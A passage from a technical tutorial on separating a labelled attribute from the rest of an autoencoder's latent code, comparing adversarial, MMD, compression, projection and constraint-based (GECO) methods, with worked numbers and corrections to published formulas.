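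L_aux has a weight of 1, and the KL term has a weight of 0.005 in their main editing experiment. With a well-trained adversary, a given amount of label information in z therefore adds about 200 times as much to the encoder's loss through L_aux as through the KL term. Their model failed at editing without L_aux.

The cross-entropy in the paper is missing its minus sign. With the formula as printed, the auxiliary network would learn to predict the wrong label, and the encoder would learn to help it predict the right one. The rest of the paper makes sense only with the minus sign.

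### Fader Networks

The model of Lample and colleagues plays the same game without a variational autoencoder. The encoder turns an image into one fixed code z, with no noise and no prior, and the decoder D receives z and the label. The two losses are

```
adversary:            − log r(y|z)
encoder and decoder:  ‖ D(z,y) − x ‖²  −  λ log r(1−y|z)
```

The encoder's loss uses the flipped label 1−y. It falls as the adversary gives more probability to the wrong answer.

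A high weight λ removes so much information from z that the images blur, while a low one leaves the decoder with little need for y. Lample and colleagues start with λ = 0, which is ordinary autoencoder training, and raise it linearly to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 iterations. They call this schedule critical because without it the adversary's loss affected the encoder too much, even at low weights. They also found it very helpful to switch off a random 30 per cent of the adversary's units at each step.

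A Fader encoder adds no noise to its latent code, which may make it easier to hide the label from the adversary. In a VAE, the noise in z masks differences much smaller than σ. Without that noise, the encoder could in principle keep the label in differences too small for the adversary to detect, and the decoder could learn to amplify them because it trains together with the encoder.

For each attribute, Lample and colleagues had ten raters judge 100 images in which the model had switched that attribute. The raters recognised the new value in 97 per cent of judgements for smiling, 77 per cent for glasses and 66 per cent for an open or closed mouth. In a separate test, raters took 45 per cent of the images with switched glasses for real photographs, compared with 89 per cent of the real photographs.

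The added glasses varied in shape and colour from face to face. Lample and colleagues count this in the model's favour because the glasses suit the face, but it is a drawback for transfer. The label input is one bit in training (though a user can set it to intermediate values at test time), so the variation must come from z, which means the recipient's face determines the style of the glasses.

### From mutual information to an entropy term

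Klys and colleagues reach their adversary from the requirement I(y;z) = 0. Of the two terms in I(y;z) = H(y) − H(y|z), the dataset fixes H(y), since no choice of network weights changes how many people wear glasses. Minimising the mutual information therefore means maximising H(y|z):

```
H(y|z)  =  − E[ Σ p(y|z) log p(y|z) ]
```

The sum runs over the label values and the average over codes. Two parts of this expression are out of reach. The average over all codes is intractable, so Klys and colleagues average over training images and draw each code from the encoder q(z|x). The true p(y|z) is unknown, so they substitute the adversary's r(y|z). This gives two objectives, which they train jointly:

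```
encoder minimises:     E[ Σ r(y|z) log r(y|z) ]
adversary maximises:   E[ log r(y|z) ]
```

The encoder's loss term is the negative entropy of the adversary's prediction, and it has a weight of 10 in the full loss. The term doesn't use the true label, so the encoder is trained to make the adversary unsure whatever the right answer is.

The paper prints H(y|z) without the minus sign, so maximising the printed expression, as the surrounding text suggests, would make the label as easy as possible to read from z. The loss that Klys and colleagues implemented correctly minimises this expression. The main text also omits the logarithm from the adversary's objective, but the appendix includes it. Omitting the logarithm in code would matter, because an adversary that maximises the average probability it gives the correct label does best by assigning a probability of 1 to whichever label is more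 likely. Its predictions would then have zero entropy, however little information z contained about the label.

### Confident errors and honest ignorance

The three encoder losses differ most when the adversary is wrong. The table gives each loss for one image with a one-bit label, in nats and without weights. Lower is better for the encoder.

| Probability the adversary gives to the true label | Creswell and colleagues: minus the cross-entropy | Lample and colleagues: cross-entropy with the flipped label | Klys and colleagues: minus the entropy |
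|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.61 | −0.06 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

In the method of Creswell and colleagues, the encoder's loss is 0.69 nats lower when the adversary is at chance than when it is confidently right, and 4.6 nats lower when it is confidently wrong. Suppose the adversary has learned that the first coordinate of z is positive for people with glasses. The encoder can greatly lower its loss by making that coordinate negative for them and positive for everyone else. The adversary is now wrong about nearly every face, but z still determines the label as completely as before, and a new classifier could easily predict the label from it. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder can switch the signs back.

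The flipped-label loss is also lower when the adversary is wrong than when it is at chance, but only by 0.68 nats, compared with 3.9. If p is the probability that the adversary gives the true label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the adversary's output (before the function that turns it into a probability) is p for Lample and colleagues, so it shrinks as the adversary becomes more wrong. For Creswell and colleagues the gradient is 1 − p, which is largest when the adversary is already wrong and close to zero when it confidently predicts the true label.

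The entropy loss is lowest when the adversary's prediction is at chance, so swapping the two codes does not reduce it. But its slope is only about 0.05 at p = 0.99, so the encoder receives a weak gradient when the adversary is very confident.

All these differences arise when the adversary's prediction r(y|z) no longer matches the true p(y|z). If the two were always equal, the losses of Creswell and colleagues and of Klys and colleagues would both average −H(y|z), and all three losses would be lowest for a z without label information.

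*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares the cross-entropy and entropy targets in a privacy setting, where a code should support one task, such as recognising a person, while hiding a sensitive label. In a toy game with one weight per network, the encoder and the adversary converged under the entropy target but circled the solution without reaching it under the cross-entropy target. Both versions converged with a differently shaped adversary, so the cross-entropy target does not always cause circling.

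They also used photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with the direction as the label to hide. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new adversary on its codes. The adversary predicted the lighting direction with 57 per cent accuracy under the cross-entropy target and 40 per cent under the entropy target, while the person's identity could be predicted with 89 per cent accuracy under both. The entropy target removed more of the lighting information, but 40 per cent is still twice what guessing would score if the five directions were equally common.

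A more recent comparison is harder to use. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) lists adversary accuracies of 80 per cent for the cross-entropy target and 16 per cent for the entropy target on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both figures in the cross-entropy row are identical to those in the paper's table for a credit dataset, which looks like a copying error. The paper also gives 57 per cent for the entropy target on the lighting task, where Roy and Boddeti report 40.

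Their design is more useful here than their table. They split the code in two and put an adversary on each part, so that neither part reveals the label assigned to the other. In a face model, the extra adversary could keep hair colour out of the glasses subspace if the images have hair colour labels.

Maximising the adversary's entropy can also leave label information in z when one label is more common than the other. In the glasses dataset of Klys and colleagues, a third of the faces wear glasses. If z contains no label information, a well-calibrated adversary predicts glasses with probability 1/3 for every face, which gives an entropy of 0.64 nats. The maximum is 0.69 nats, at probability 1/2. Until the adversary adapts, the encoder can therefore lower its loss by moving codes to regions where the adversary predicts 1/2. If that prediction is accurate, glasses are more common in those regions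 than in the dataset as a whole, so the codes carry information about the label. Penalising the distance between the adversary's prediction and the actual label frequencies would remove this incentive.

### What an adversary at chance leaves open

An adversary that ends training at chance does not show that z is clean, because any predictor that sees only z gives a bound in one direction:

```
I(y;z)  ≥  H(y) − (cross-entropy of the predictor)
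```

When the adversary performs at chance, its cross-entropy equals H(y), so the lower bound on leakage is zero, which is consistent with either no leakage or a full bit. The entropy term provides no bound, because an adversary that ignored its input and always output a probability of one half would have the highest possible entropy whatever z contained.

An adversary can fail to detect label information in the residual code for two common reasons. First, it is a finite network, and the label may sit in a pattern that it cannot represent. Second, it is always learning from codes that the encoder is about to change. Lample and colleagues note that the adversary should ideally be trained to its optimum after every change to the encoder, but this would take too much computation, so they take a single gradient step instead.

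### Fresh probes on frozen codes

A probe avoids the second problem because the encoder no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. Their encoder fed a classifier for an innocuous task, predicting either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They used an adversary to remove the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age from the encoding. The two values of each label were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

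In the sentiment experiment, the adversary stood at 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data. A probe with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0 per cent. The adversary hovered around 50 per cent in the other experiments too, and the probes did better every time:

| Task of the encoder | Hidden label | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
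|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The probe and adversary had the same architecture, so limited capacity cannot explain the gap between them. Overfitting does not explain it either, because probes trained and tested on codes of the encoder's training tweets also predicted the labels, with 58 to 64 per cent accuracy. The most likely cause is therefore that the encoder kept changing while the adversary was learning.

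Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised its weight up to fivefold, and used several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment task fell to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Some changes helped for one label and hurt for another, and none removed the leakage completely. Restarting the adversary from new random weights at intervals, which should help if the adversary has gone stale, did not improve the results further.

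Average accuracy does not show how the remaining label information is spread across images. An accuracy of 56 per cent could come from a faint trace in every code, which may be harmless for image editing because a decoder might ignore it. It could also come from a label that is perfectly legible in 12 per cent of the codes and absent from the rest, since guessing on the other 88 per cent adds 44 points. In that case, edits could fail outright on one image in eight. It is therefore worth checking whether different probes are confidently right about the same images.

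The experiment is old and uses small text encoders, where an adversary probably has an easier task than in an image autoencoder. A text encoder can predict sentiment without encoding the author's race, but an autoencoder has to encode glasses to reconstruct a face wearing them. The reconstruction loss therefore pushes the attribute back into z unless w can hold it.

Newer tests on text have not overturned the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained several kinds of nonlinear probe on each cleaned representation and reported the highest accuracy. They compared their own method, which uses no adversary, with five earlier ones, including an adversarial method that fine-tunes the language model BERT. On fine-tuned BERT, even after the best of the five, probes predicted the label 12 to 14 percentage points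 more accurately than always guessing the more common value, depending on the dataset. The adversarial method therefore left a gap at least that large. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, still cite the 2018 finding to argue that adversarial training alone does not guarantee removal. They replace the adversary with a penalty on statistical dependence, but still check the result with probes.

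When to stop training also matters. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which attaches one small adversary to a language model that summarises hospital notes, reports that the balance between leakage and usefulness does not always improve steadily during training. The last saved version of a model may therefore leak more than an earlier one, and the adversary's own score does not reliably show which version leaks least. Lample and colleagues chose among their saved models by reconstruction error, by a classifier's predictions on images with the attribute switched, and finally by eye. That procedure favours models whose decoder responds to the label, but it does not measure how much label information remains in z. Measuring this requires training new probes on each candidate's frozen codes and testing them on images that neither the encoder nor the probes have seen.

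## Separating the subspaces with constraints instead of an adversary

An adversary lags behind an encoder that keeps changing. One solution is to replace the adversary with a formula that calculates from the codes how far z is from meeting the requirement. The formula needs no training, so it doesn't lag. However, it can be too coarse to detect the label, and several of the methods below remove less information from z than their derivations suggest.

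### Matching the codes of the two groups

If z has the same distribution for people with glasses as for people without, z is independent of the label. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) adds a penalty on the difference between the two distributions. Its decoder receives the label directly, so the model has no w.

A simple penalty would be the distance between the average codes of the two groups, but this misses a lot. Suppose that z is a single number, which is −1 or +1 equally often for people with glasses and always 0 for people without. Both groups average 0, yet z gives away the label every time. Louizos and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares codes in pairs:

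```
MMD  =    mean k(z,z′), both codes from images with y = 1
        + mean k(z,z′), both codes from images with y = 0
        − 2 × mean k(z,z′), one code from each group

k(z,z′)  =  exp( −γ ‖z − z′‖² )
```

The similarity k is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as codes get further apart. In the example, with γ = 1, the three terms are 0.51, 1 and −0.74, so the MMD is 0.77. With unlimited data, the MMD for this choice of k is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An adversary may be too small to represent the pattern that reveals the label, but the MMD does not have this weakness in principle.

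With real batches, the usefulness of the penalty depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.01, the MMD of the same example is only 0.0003. In a batch with 50 images of each kind, chance differences between two identical distributions would give about 0.0004 on average, so the penalty would be indistinguishable from sampling noise even though the label is easy to read from the codes. At γ = 100, the MMD is 1.5, but the similarity between codes one unit apart and its slope are both practically zero, so the encoder gets no useful gradient. The right γ also depends on the number of dimensions. Two codes drawn from a 50-dimensional standard Gaussian lie at a squared distance of about 100, so a kernel with γ = 1 is far too narrow.

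Louizos and colleagues approximate the MMD with 500 random cosine features to avoid computing the kernel for every pair of samples. Their formula for the features contains √(2/γ), but the kernel as they define it requires √(2γ), so anyone who copies both formulas will get a different kernel width from the one intended.

They tested the method on a set of faces lit from five directions, which Roy and Boddeti later used too. The label to remove was the lighting direction. Logistic regression predicted it with 96 per cent accuracy from the raw pixels and 56.5 per cent from z. A random forest scored 43.5 per cent on z. Accuracy on the person's identity rose from 78 to 85 per cent, so the code stayed useful. But logistic regression on z was still nearly three times as accurate as guessing among the five directions. Roy and Boddeti's adversaries left a similar amount of lighting information, though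 the classifiers used to measure it differed.

These figures come from random draws of z. Louizos and colleagues found that using noisy draws instead of the mean μ helped with invariance. Klys and colleagues decode the mean when they edit a face, and the mean may contain more information about the label than a noisy draw. A probe should therefore use the same version of the code as the edit. Klys and colleagues call the MMD an interesting option for the CSVAE but did not try it.

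### Compressing z when the decoder already has the label

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive an upper bound on leakage. They start from an identity that holds for any three variables:

```
I(z;y)  =  I(z;x)  −  I(z;x|y)  +  I(z;y|x)
```

1. The last term is zero if the encoder sees only the image. Once x is fixed, the only thing that still varies in z is the encoder's noise, which has nothing to do with the label.
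2. The first term equals the average KL divergence between q(z|x) and q(z), where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset.
3. The middle term is what z adds about the image for someone who knows the label. It equals H(x|y) − H(x|z,y).
4. A decoder that receives z and y has an average loss of −E[log p(x|z,y)]. This is never below H(x|z,y), just as no classifier's cross-entropy is below the entropy of the label.

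Together these give

```
I(z;y)  ≤  E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ]  −  H(x|y)  −  E[ log p(x|z,y) ]
```

H(x|y) depends only on the dataset. The usual KL term, which compares q(z|x) with the prior, is at least as large as the one above, so it gives a valid but looser bound.

The bound shows how compression can remove the label from z without an adversary. Removing a copy of the label from z lowers the KL term without worsening reconstruction, as in any conditional VAE. Removing Ana's pose also lowers the KL term, but with a good decoder, reconstruction then worsens by about as much.

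With the prior in place of q(z), the right-hand side is the loss of a conditional VAE with a KL weight of 1, minus H(x|y). A conditional VAE that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore have no leakage. Nobody knows H(x|y) for photographs of faces, so the bound can't be computed. It is also probably very loose. A one-bit label can leak at most 0.69 nats, so the bound is informative only if the model's loss is within 0.69 nats of the theoretical minimum, and that loss is summed over thousands of pixel values.

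Moyer and colleagues add the bound to the conditional VAE with a weight λ and maximise

```
E[ − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )  −  λ KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) )  +  (1+λ) log p(x|z,y) ]
```

Raising λ does not change the balance between compression and reconstruction in the exact objective. The average KL divergence to the prior equals I(x;z) plus the mismatch between q(z) and p(z), and substituting this sum gives both I(x;z) and the reconstruction term the weight 1 + λ. A larger λ therefore only reduces the relative influence of the mismatch with the prior. The stronger compression in practice probably comes from an approximation. Since q(z) is hard to compute, Moyer and colleagues replace the KL divergence to q(z) with the average KL divergence between the code distributions of pairs of images, which is never smaller and usually much larger.

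*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) starts from the same identity and reports that I(z;x) and I(z;x|y) needed different multipliers to trade fairness against accuracy effectively. That fits the calculation above, since equal weights do not change the balance. A larger weight on I(z;x) compresses z further, but removes information about pose and lighting along with the label.

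In their main test, Moyer and colleagues removed gender from 45,222 US census records while keeping a code that predicts wealth. They trained fresh probes on each finished code:

| Method | Probe accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common value | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| MMD penalty, Louizos and colleagues | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| An earlier adversarial method | 88.8% | 83.1% |
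| Compression, Moyer and colleagues | 77.6% | 84.2% |

Compression removed more information about the attribute than the other two methods without hurting task performance, but the probe still did ten points better than guessing. When Moyer and colleagues used logistic regression as the probe, they reproduced the lower leakage that Louizos and colleagues had reported, so most of the information left by the MMD penalty seems to be in patterns that a linear probe cannot use. The methods hardly differed on a smaller dataset of 1,000 credit records.

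They also switched the labels of handwritten digits. Slant and thickness carried over to the new digit, but some styles did not transfer between curved and straight digits.

In a split code, the decoder receives w instead of y. The same derivation then limits I(z;w), which also limits leakage if w determines the label. But H(x|w) replaces H(x|y) in the bound and is no longer a constant. It shrinks as w encodes more of the image, which weakens the bound. So w needs its own KL penalty in addition to the compression of z.

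### Projecting the code onto label directions

Another option is to decide which directions of the code belong to the attribute. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection*, do this with a matrix M that the model learns together with the autoencoder. Write h for the whole code. The matrix has one row per attribute, and w = Mh. The rest of the code is z = Nh, where the rows of N are perpendicular to those of M. Two terms join the autoencoder's loss:

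```
L₁  =  ‖ M h − y ‖²
L₂  =  ‖ h − Mᵀ y ‖²
```

L₁ trains each number in w to match its label in y. L₂ approximates the squared length of z without using N. If the rows of M are perpendicular and have length 1, h is the sum of Mᵀw and Nᵀz, so subtracting Mᵀw from h leaves a vector as long as z. Since L₁ keeps w close to y, y can replace w in this subtraction. Li and colleagues do not force M to have such rows, but minimising the two terms moves M towards having them.

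Suppose each code has two numbers and there is one attribute, with y = 1 for glasses and y = −1 for no glasses. Let M = (0.6, 0.8) and N = (−0.8, 0.6), and let Ana's code be h = (0.2, 1.1).

- Her attribute code is w = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1, so L₁ is zero.
- Her residual code is z = −0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.5.
- L₂ is (0.2 − 0.6)² + (1.1 − 0.8)² = 0.25, which is z².
- To remove her glasses, one subtracts Mᵀ(w − y_new) = (1.2, 1.6) from h. The new code is (−1.0, −0.5), for which w = −1 and z is still 0.5.

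L₂ penalises everything in z, and the reconstruction loss counteracts this penalty where the decoder needs the information. A copy of the label in z increases L₂ without helping a decoder that already receives w, so training should remove it. But L₂ measures the length of z, not the information in it. If z were 0.01 for everyone with glasses and −0.01 for everyone without, L₂ would be only 0.0001, and z would still determine the label. An encoder without noise could keep the label in z this way, as in a Fader Network. Values along perpendicular directions can also be correlated, so even a perfectly orthogonal M does not make w and z independent.

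For transfer, the bigger problem is L₁, which pulls w to exactly 1 for everyone with glasses, whether the frames are thick or thin. z then has to encode the style of the frames, so exchanging w between Ana and Ben would change nothing. The method can switch attributes, but its w has the same limitation as the single label bit of a conditional VAE.

The projection method can switch many attributes with one model. Li and colleagues trained it on all 40 CelebA attributes at once and compared it with a Fader Network and with AttGAN, an editor that checks its output with an attribute classifier. When the requested edit was a woman with a beard, 52 per cent of the projection method's images passed a classifier's check, compared with 41 per cent of AttGAN's and 3 per cent of the Fader Network's. The Fader Network works best with one attribute at a time, so training on all 40 puts it at a disadvantage.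 AttGAN scored 7.3 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), while the projection method scored 35.0. Li and colleagues note that AttGAN often returns the image unchanged when an edit fails, which improves its score.

The two terms still need a weight α relative to the reconstruction loss. If α is too large, the outputs drift towards the average training image. Li and colleagues set α to the number of pixel values divided by the combined size of y and h, arguing that each pixel contributes one gradient to the code. This is a sensible starting point, but it does not determine how much of the label remains in z.

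### Anchoring a colour to one coordinate

In the projection method, training chooses the direction of each attribute. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead choose the direction beforehand. Their model is a small autoencoder without a variational part, which encodes a colour as a code h of four or five numbers and scales it to length 1. They assign the concept "red" to the first coordinate, so its anchor is v = (1, 0, 0, 0). The main terms are

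```
attraction:   1 − h · v            for samples labelled red
repulsion:    max(0, h · v), h₁²   for all samples
```

Another term spreads the codes over the sphere. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples were labelled red, and the labels were noisy, but red still ended up in its intended place in all 60 training runs.

To test the separation, Fraser and Wielopolski deleted the first coordinate from the network and measured the error on each colour. With attraction alone, the error rose from 0 to 0.33 for red, but also to 0.34 for cyan. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, so its code was probably near −1 on the same coordinate. Attraction brings red into its subspace but does not keep other colours out. With repulsion added, the error was 0.34 for red and 0 for the other six test colours. A random colour would give an error of 0.33 for red, so the remaining coordinates gave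 the decoder no information about red. These numbers come from one model per design, which Fraser and Wielopolski picked from the 60 runs partly because its deletions were selective.

For an attribute split, attraction corresponds to a loss that brings glasses into w, and repulsion to one that keeps eyebrows out of w. Neither loss removes glasses from z. The fixed length of the code also creates a leak. The squared coordinates add up to 1, so the coordinates other than the first have a combined length of √(1 − h₁²), and a probe can use this length to recover h₁ except for its sign. Fraser and Wielopolski rescale the code after deleting a coordinate, so the decoder doesn't receive this length. Anyone who wants a clean z on a sphere would have to do the same before using it. Colours are also an easy case, because three numbers describe each one completely.

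### Fixed weights and limits

All the methods so far add a penalty whose weight somebody has to choose. The CSVAE has five such weights: 20 for reconstruction, 1 for the KL term of w, 0.2 for the KL term of z, 10 for the entropy term against the adversary, and 1 for the adversary's own objective. Klys and colleagues found them by a grid search, judging models partly by numbers and partly by eye, and used the same values in all their experiments.

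The weights determine how much a change in one term of the loss counts relative to a change in another. Making the adversary completely unsure about a one-bit label lowers the CSVAE's loss by at most 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. An improvement of 0.35 nats in the reconstruction term, at a weight of 20, lowers it by about the same amount. That is a small improvement if the code sums the reconstruction term over all 12,288 pixel values, but a large one if it averages them. If the code sums them, doubling the width and height of the images makes the reconstruction term about four times as large, so the same weights do much less to keep label information out of z. In either case, we can't tell from the weights 20 and 10 how much leakage the finished model will have.

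A limit states the result instead. One minimises the reconstruction loss R under the condition that the leakage L is at most ε. The standard method adds a multiplier λ, which must not be negative:

```
R  +  λ ( L − ε )
```

The networks minimise this expression while λ is updated to maximise it. λ grows when L is above the limit ε, which penalises leakage more heavily, and shrinks when L is below it. If λ is fixed, the term λε is constant and has no effect on training, leaving an ordinary penalty. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, makes this point about VAEs with a hand-chosen KL weight. These VAEs can be derived from a limit on the KL term, but because the multiplier is set by hand, the model can exceed the limit and incur a penalty.

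### The GECO algorithm

Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, use such limits to control reconstruction. Their algorithm, GECO, minimises the KL term under the condition that the average of a constraint C is at most zero. For reconstruction, with D(z) as the decoder's output,

```
C     =  ‖ x − D(z) ‖²  −  κ²
loss  =  KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )  +  λ C
```

where κ² is the largest squared error that the user will accept. Training starts with λ = 1 and repeats these steps:

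1. Encode a batch of images, draw z and decode it.
2. Compute the average of C over the batch.
3. Update a moving average of C, with 99 per cent of the old value and 1 per cent of the new one. This smooths out differences between batches.
4. Change the encoder and decoder to lower the loss with the current λ.
5. Multiply λ by exp(ηC), where C is the moving average and η a small step size.

Suppose κ² is 60, summed over all pixel values, and the current error is 90. Then C is 30, and with η = 0.001 the multiplier λ grows by 3 per cent per step. If the error stayed at 90, λ would double in 23 steps. When the error falls to 50, C is −10 and λ shrinks by 1 per cent per step, which gives the KL term more influence. λ stays positive because each update multiplies it rather than adding to it.

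In a typical run, training mainly reduces reconstruction error until it meets the limit, then compresses the codes while keeping the error near the limit. Rezende and Viola trained an image model on CIFAR-10 once in the ordinary way and once with GECO, using the first run's error as the limit. The GECO run reached the same error with a lower KL term. This helps a split code because it leaves less room in z for a copy of the label.

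The user still has to choose the tolerance κ, but this is easier than choosing a weight. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (De Boom, Wauthier and colleagues, 2020) argues that the effect of a tolerance is directly visible in the reconstructed images, whereas a weight on the latent space is abstract.

### An attribute split with two limits

No published model with separate codes w and z appears to train with limits on both reconstruction error and leakage. The following is therefore a derivation from the parts above:

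```
minimise     KL( q(w|x,y) ‖ p(w|y) )  +  KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
subject to   E ‖ x − D(w,z) ‖²  ≤  κ²
             L(z,y)  ≤  ε
```

Each limit has its own multiplier, updated as in step 5 using that limit's violation. The two violations differ greatly in size, perhaps 30 for the squared error and 0.05 for the MMD, so each multiplier also needs its own step size. The CSVAE's hand-set weights of 20 and 10 are no longer needed, but one still has to choose the balance between the two KL terms.

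The closest published method is from *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018). It minimises the reconstruction loss under limits on leakage and adjusts the multipliers during training. The decoder receives the label directly, so there is no w, and reconstruction is the objective rather than a limit. The paper also shows that several earlier methods, including that of Louizos and colleagues, approximate the same problem with fixed multipliers.

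L is hard to choose with either of their two measures of leakage. The first, the KL term of z, is never smaller than the true leakage, but constraining it also limits all the other information in z. A limit of 0.1 nats would leave almost no room for information about the face. The second, the label's entropy minus an adversary's cross-entropy, concerns only the label. But it requires a second network again, and Song and colleagues point out that it is a guaranteed upper bound only if the adversary is optimal.

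The MMD avoids both problems but is not in nats, so ε has no direct meaning. It is also above zero even when z contains no information about the label, because two random samples from the same distribution always differ a little. In a batch of 64 faces, 21 of them with glasses, this effect alone can produce an average MMD of up to 0.07. If ε is below that level, the constraint cannot be met and λ grows for as long as training continues. Shuffling the labels in a batch and recomputing the MMD gives the level.

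A multiplier that keeps growing can also be a sign of a design fault. If w is too small to hold the style of the frames, the decoder needs z to supply the rest. z then cannot satisfy both limits, so both multipliers rise. With fixed weights, training would settle on a compromise with some blur and some leakage, and the training record would not show why. A larger w or a looser κ fixes the problem.

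The limit on squared error may still let the decoder leave out thin glasses frames. If the frames cover 1 per cent of the pixels and omitting them makes a squared error of 0.25 on each of those values, the average error over the image rises by only 0.0025, which a reasonable κ might allow. Rezende and Viola also tried a constraint based on a classifier's output for the reconstructed image, which could prevent this by requiring that the classifier still find glasses in the reconstruction. Their printed formula has the wrong sign for this purpose, since it would keep the probability of the true label below κ. The constraint should be C = κ minus that probability.

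## Keeping the residual subspace informative

Adversaries, MMD penalties and limits on leakage all discourage label information in z, but none of them discourages a z that carries no information at all. Such a z passes every leakage test while w encodes the whole image. Keeping z informative requires limiting what w can hold or adding a loss that falls only if z describes the image.

### The shortcut problem

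Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, call this failure the shortcut problem and study it with computer-rendered cars. The viewpoint is the attribute and belongs in w, while the car type belongs in z. Training uses pairs of images, x₁ and x₂, that show the same car from different viewpoints. The decoder D has to rebuild each image from its own w and its partner's z:

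```
‖ x₁ − D(w₁,z₂) ‖²  +  ‖ x₂ − D(w₂,z₁) ‖²
```

The exchange removes any benefit from storing the viewpoint in z, because the partner's viewpoint doesn't help to reconstruct this image. But w₁ comes from the same image that the decoder has to reconstruct, so it can encode both the car and the viewpoint. The decoder can then ignore z and still reach as low a loss as with a clean split. If we use such a decoder to show the car of x₁ from the viewpoint of a third image x₃, it returns x₃.

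The simplest defence is to make w too small to describe a whole image. Szabó and colleagues gave z 1,024 dimensions and tried 2, 16 and 128 for w, on about 3,000 training cars seen from 24 angles. With two dimensions, the model combined viewpoints and cars correctly. The results got worse as w grew, and at 128 dimensions the codes for different viewpoints no longer formed separate groups. The CSVAE's two dimensions per attribute give the same protection. However, the right size isn't known in advance. For glasses, w must have room for every style of frame but not for a face. Szabó and colleagues object that finding this size takes slow trial and error.

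Szabó, Hu and colleagues, in *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer*, prefer to add a network that judges pairs of images. It receives x₁ with either x₂ or the combined image D(w₃,z₁), and learns to tell which pairs are real. If the decoder ignores z, the combined pair shows two different cars, which the network can easily detect. They prove that this removes the shortcut if training reaches the global optimum. In their experiments, image quality no longer depended on the size of w.

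This solution needs pairs that share everything except the attribute, and glasses labels alone aren't enough to find two photographs of the same person. On CelebA, Szabó and colleagues instead paired faces with the same label and exchanged w, the code for glasses. This allows the opposite shortcut, in which z encodes the whole face, including the glasses, and the decoder ignores w.

Pair training also leaves a problem called the reference ambiguity, in which the meaning of w depends on z. For example, w could encode the angle clockwise for one car and anticlockwise for another. The two codes would still be independent and the reconstructions perfect, but a transferred viewpoint would come out mirrored. The cars on a white background did not show this problem, but some rendered chairs were flipped, and the same code produced different angles for large and thin boats.

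### A second reconstruction from z alone

DisCoVR, which Slavutsky and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, needs only ordinary labels. It assumes that images arise in the same steps as in the CSVAE, and it has the same encoders, q(z|x) and q(w|x,y). The main difference is that it has two decoders. One draws the image from w and z, and the other draws it from z alone. With r as the adversary, the objective is

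```
E[ log p(x|w,z) ]  +  E[ log p(x|z) ]
   −  α₁ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
   −  α₂ KL( q(w|x,y) ‖ p(w|y) )
   −  E[ log r(y|z) ]
```

The encoders and decoders maximise this expression, and the adversary minimises it. The last term is the adversary's cross-entropy, so the encoder has the same target as in the method of Creswell and colleagues, and is also rewarded for making the adversary confidently wrong. The other terms combine two lower bounds, one on log p(x) for a model with only z and one on log p(x|y) for the full model. Both bounds contain the KL term for z, so its weight α₁ would be 2 if Slavutsky and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand.

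An empty z now makes the second reconstruction worse, because the z-only decoder could at best draw the average face. But this reconstruction also improves when z encodes whether the person wears glasses, so the term that keeps z informative in DisCoVR also encourages leakage, which the adversary has to counteract. In a conditional VAE, a bare copy of the label in z wouldn't help, because the decoder already receives y.

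An experiment on the swiss roll shows how strong this reward can be. Slavutsky and colleagues generated 20,000 points, labelled the two halves of the roll and flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. They then trained DisCoVR with different adversary weights and estimated the mutual information, in nats, between each code and the label:

| Adversary weight | I(y;z) | I(y;w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
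| 4 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

The same estimator gives 0.055 for an ideal w. Nearly all the available label information was therefore in z, the wrong subspace, when there was no adversary. It was still in z at an adversary weight of 4, but most of it had moved to w at a weight of 6. The user has to find this threshold, just as a user who relies on a small w has to find the right size for it.

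### The prior, the adversary and the training loop

The prior on w is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for each label value, centred on the average z of the images with that label:

```
p(w|y=k)  =  N( μ_k, I ),     μ_k  =  average of z over images with y = k
```

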